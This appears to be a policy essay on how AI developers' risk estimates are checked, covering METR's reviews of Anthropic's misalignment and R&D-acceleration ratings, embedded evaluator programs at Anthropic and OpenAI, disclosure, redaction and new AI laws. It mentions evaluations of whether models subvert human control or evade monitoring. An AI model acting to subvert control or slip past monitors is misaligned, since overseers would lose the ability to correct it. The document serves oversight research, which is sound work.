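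Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who all work at METR, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Nikola Jurkovic had also co-written the AI 2027 timelines forecast. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited capabilities rather than to its safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

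Anthropic and METR gave similar ratings for different reasons. The table uses invented numbers to show why the reasons matter. Each column multiplies three probabilities to get the same risk today.

| | Low mainly because of alignment and safeguards | Low mainly because of limited ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system attempts serious harm | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that it is able to cause it | 50% | 1% |
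| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| **Risk today** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| **Risk if the chance that it is able rises to 80%** | **0.16%** | **8%** |

The two arguments lead to the same answer about today's system, but to answers that differ by a factor of 50 about a more capable one. Anthropic's case also relies partly on the system's limited ability, so the disagreement is about how much its other claims add. How much they add is still the most important thing for a company or government to know, because AI systems are improving quickly and a rating based on limited ability could soon be out of date.

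Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders can't fully check that judgment. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Its feedback before publication led to small changes in wording and method but changed no conclusions.

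Claude, Anthropic's own AI system, also reviewed the misalignment assessment, and the company's report includes that review. The review may catch inconsistencies, but it can't count as independent, because the assessment is about whether systems like Claude can be trusted.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk claims, with varying access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. For METR's (2026) review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared passages that it withheld from the public.

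The strongest example of a reply came that May. Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support that rating. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It also listed the differences between the two, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic responded.

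METR reviewed the same risk again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As in the misalignment review, a reader who knew only that METR agreed with the rating would have missed the warning that mattered for deciding what to do next. METR had much more access this time but could publish less of what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

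### Applying this to a number

No numerical AI risk model appears to have had a review like Lewis's. The reviews of Carlsmith's report are probably the closest example. The reviewers had a clear task and got published replies, but Carlsmith worked for the organization that chose them, and neither he nor the organization had promised to act on their findings.

| Review | Who set the task | What reviewers could see | Response |
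|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, on the reactor study | The regulator, after a complaint from Congress | The final study, with help from the regulator's staff | The regulator withdrew its support for the summary and the total |
| Carlsmith's reviewers | Open Philanthropy, his employer | His report | Published replies |
| titotal, on AI 2027 | Nobody | The write-up and code | Replies and corrections |
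| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic's rating | An arrangement with Anthropic | The internal risk report | Feedback before publication |

A reviewer of an AI risk estimate could borrow a technique from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend a thorough search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. They want some of the searchers to come from outside the company and have the explicit goal of finding flaws. Each defeater stays open until someone refutes it or changes the system or the argument to address it.

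They then looked at how doubts add up in part of an argument that an AI system would not help cybercriminals. This part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, the total would be only 70%. These calculations assume that the doubts are independent. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the doubts share a cause can add them instead, because the sum is an upper limit on the total doubt however they are related. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%.

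Barrett and colleagues also separate the probability that a claim states from confidence in the argument behind it. A forecaster can say that tomorrow will be sunny and add that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. The same distinction can change a risk estimate a lot. Suppose a model puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 0.1%, and reviewers are 95% confident that the model is sound. If it isn't sound, they think the risk could be 10%. The overall risk is then:

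0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the model's figure, and most of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. If an improved model gave 0.001%, the total would fall only to 0.5%, unless the reviewers also became more confident in the model. Von Hippel similarly doubted that anyone could be highly confident that the chance of a reactor meltdown was far below the limit set by experience, because the calculation had to cover so many known and unknown ways for a plant to fail. The formula's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the 10%, and there may be even less evidence for it than for the model's own inputs.

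Reviewers rarely have time to investigate every defeater. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how likely they are to be right, how much they would matter and how much work they would take to resolve. In the invented cyberattack model from earlier, the expected damage is $72 million a year. One defeater has a 30% chance of being right and would double the estimate, so its expected effect is about $22 million. Another has only a 5% chance of being right but would multiply the estimate by 20, so its expected effect is about $68 million. The reviewers should start with the second unless it would take more than about three times as much work.

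Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on these doubts, but they still expect that trying to do so will improve safety cases. A review panel could therefore use the ranking to plan its work without publishing the probabilities behind it.

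## What has to be disclosed for a check to be possible

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true speedup was more than two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but readers couldn't know that a small error in the estimate would make it false.

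Reviewers can check only what modelers release. The table lists what modelers can disclose, from least to most, and what each addition allows outsiders to do.

| Released | Checks it permits |
|---|---|
| Headline figure | Compare it with other estimates and, if it has a date and a clear definition, with later events |
| Structure | Look for missing steps, reverse the argument, or ask other experts to estimate the same steps |
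| Input values and ranges | Recalculate the total, replace a disputed input, and test which inputs matter most |
| Reasons and individual expert answers | Pool the answers differently, find misread questions, and see whether the same people are pessimistic throughout |
| Data and code | Re-run the model, run it backward, refit its curves and find bugs |
| Past versions | Score old forecasts, and separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of a new structure |

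In the invented cyberattack model with an expected damage of $72 million, a reader who has the model's structure and four inputs can change the success rate from 8% to 5% and see the expected damage fall to $45 million. Readers can check more if they also have the experts' individual answers and notes. Suppose the 8% is the average of five experts' answers: 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 26%. The last expert's notes show that they estimated the chance that at least one of a group's six attempts succeeds, which corresponds to about 5% per attempt. A reader who had only the 8% could not have found this mistake. Correcting it lowers the average to 3.8% and the expected damage to about $34 million.

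Modelers sometimes skip a rung, as DeepMind did when it published the constants of its scaling law without the data.

### What the main models released

| Model | What readers have | A check this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues' phishing network | Structure, as an illustration | Look for missing variables |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Structure, single values and some ranges | Recalculate the added harm with lower cybercrime losses |
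| GovAI's worm survey | Structure, the authors' values, each group's median answers and some reasons | See which attackers each group worries about |
| SaferAI's cyber models | Structure, sensitivity results and some answers from unnamed experts | Trace why AI appears to make some attackers less effective |
| Carlsmith's 2021 report | Structure, values, ranges, reasons and the reviewers' estimates | Find the premise that divides Carlsmith from Soares |
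| Epoch's Direct Approach | Structure, values and a code notebook | Re-run it with a corrected scaling law |
| AI Futures Project's forecasts | Structure, each forecaster's values, reasons, code and dated past inputs | Run the model backward, or score an old forecast |

Carlsmith's model is now harder to check, because his 2022 revision gave a new total without new probabilities for the premises. Releasing code doesn't answer every question either, since the gap between Epoch's two versions is still unexplained.

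The AI Futures Project has disclosed the most, partly because disclosure carries little risk for it. It sells no AI system, and a forecast of when AI will automate coding contains no instructions for an attack. Someone modeling biological risks who was equally committed to openness would have to withhold more.

### Reasons for holding back

A detailed model of a cyber or biological attack lists the steps, estimates how often each one fails and shows where AI would help most, so attackers could use it as a plan. How much they would gain depends on what is already public. SaferAI took its attack steps from the public MITRE ATT&CK catalog, but Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report that no equivalent exists for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For those risks, even the model's structure may be sensitive.

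Companies also have commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly. This is a problem for reviewers because a model of how fast AI is accelerating AI research depends on those inputs.

Liability is usually a harder problem than expert anonymity, which modelers can protect by replacing names with labels. Suppose a developer publishes an estimate of a 2% yearly chance that criminals will use its system in a billion-dollar attack, and then such an attack happens. The victims' lawyers would quote the estimate as evidence that the developer knew about the risk. A competitor that had never estimated the risk would have no such document, so the more careful developer could end up in more legal trouble.

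### Tiered disclosure and safe harbor

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe supported sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios, parameters and some parts of the model's structure for trusted technical bodies. Each recipient's access would depend on its security clearance or legal mandate. Security researchers face a similar choice about how much to publish when they find a software flaw, because a public warning helps defenders prepare but can also help attackers.

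To deal with liability, participants suggested safe-harbor rules to protect people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has a way to reduce it. They also wanted a trusted third party, outside government and industry, to help organizations share information. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The example is imperfect because NASA is a government agency, but a different agency penalizes pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI safe harbor would need a similar limit, or a company could disclose an alarming estimate, do nothing about it and claim protection when the harm occurred.

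Participants also suggested that sharing a model's structure may often be more useful than sharing its raw parameter values, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. Past reviews partly support this. The largest single correction to the AI 2027 timelines forecast changed its structure and added 13 months. Soares needed only Carlsmith's list of steps to object that Carlsmith should have listed what safety requires instead.

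But disclosing the structure alone would not have revealed the forecast's research bug, because the written description matched both the intended formula and the faulty one. Other errors are visible only in the values. Lewis and colleagues could show that the reactor study's control-rod estimate was arbitrary because they had its two bounds, which differed by a factor of a million.

Modelers can often release working code without the sensitive values, and the AI 2027 bug would have shown up even with invented inputs. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.2 today and by 5 when a superhuman coder arrives. If a reviewer goes back from today by a fifth of the distance between those two points, the faulty formula gives a multiplier of 0.9, which would mean AI was slowing research down, while the intended formula gives 1.1.

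The workshop's advice is therefore sound only if "structure" includes the code, not just a diagram. The public could then look for bugs using made-up inputs while a technical body checked the real inputs. Modelers could also publish which inputs affect the result most without giving their values, though in an attack model that ranking may show attackers where AI would help them most.

### Outside access in late 2026

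AI companies already share more with some reviewers than with the public, under terms they negotiate with each reviewer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working toward an answer).

In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators work at the company and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment rating came out the same month, but under older terms that gave the company a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings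 to be redacted.

Even without a veto, a company can withhold a lot through redactions. For METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers had little more than a headline figure.

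METR was also allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR went further and judged the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. A reviewer who has seen the full text can at least tell readers whether a redaction hides something important.

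OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It names four outside organizations whose staff will work with the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The company had already set out principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was time to fix problems before publication.

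Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six works inside OpenAI to study whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

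METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which of its access requests OpenAI declined. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction because a company's most capable models may be in internal use before the public knows about them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

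OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the program falls far short of that promise. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

None of the four has announced a review of a numerical risk model. Their work could improve some of the inputs to such a model, such as how often a system misbehaves and how often monitors catch it. But a model of AI misuse also needs estimates of attackers, defenses and damage, which depend mostly on events outside the company.

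Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the discussion of audits has started too early, because companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and no one has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

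Cotra's argument is a good reason not to treat private access as a substitute for publication. Six people with excellent access might correct one company's estimate, but researchers elsewhere can't learn from the correction or challenge it unless they see the evidence. But private access is clearly better than none when publishing the evidence would help attackers.

### What the law requires

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to modeling and estimating systemic risks. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. For each model, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report with their risk estimates, the results of their risk modeling, and their assumptions about how people will use the model. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These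 conditions are much like the signposts in an assumption register.

The code also requires signatories to estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and to give the assumptions and uncertainties behind that estimate. The estimate may be a range of dates. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

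California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security information, but must keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception gives some protection to a company whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong, but it is narrower than the safe harbor that workshop participants wanted.

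A published framework may contain little that anyone can recalculate. Jackson and colleagues' paper on thresholds compares the cyber thresholds in companies' frameworks. Google's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a quantity, but Google's threshold gives no figure for it, so two analysts with identical estimates could disagree about whether a system had crossed the threshold.

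New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Under the first state law of its kind, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

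The European code is the only one of the four that clearly requires developers to explain the assumptions behind their estimates, and they must give the full explanation to the regulator but not to the public. Neither the code nor California's law requires numerical ranges or sensitivity results, and the New York and Illinois laws don't appear to either. An Illinois audit could expose a weak risk estimate if the auditor examines how the company produced it. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a framework that doesn't require a range.

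Touzet and colleagues outline a stronger arrangement, in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The auditors would need everything on the ladder, including the code and past versions, even if the public received only the structure and the total.
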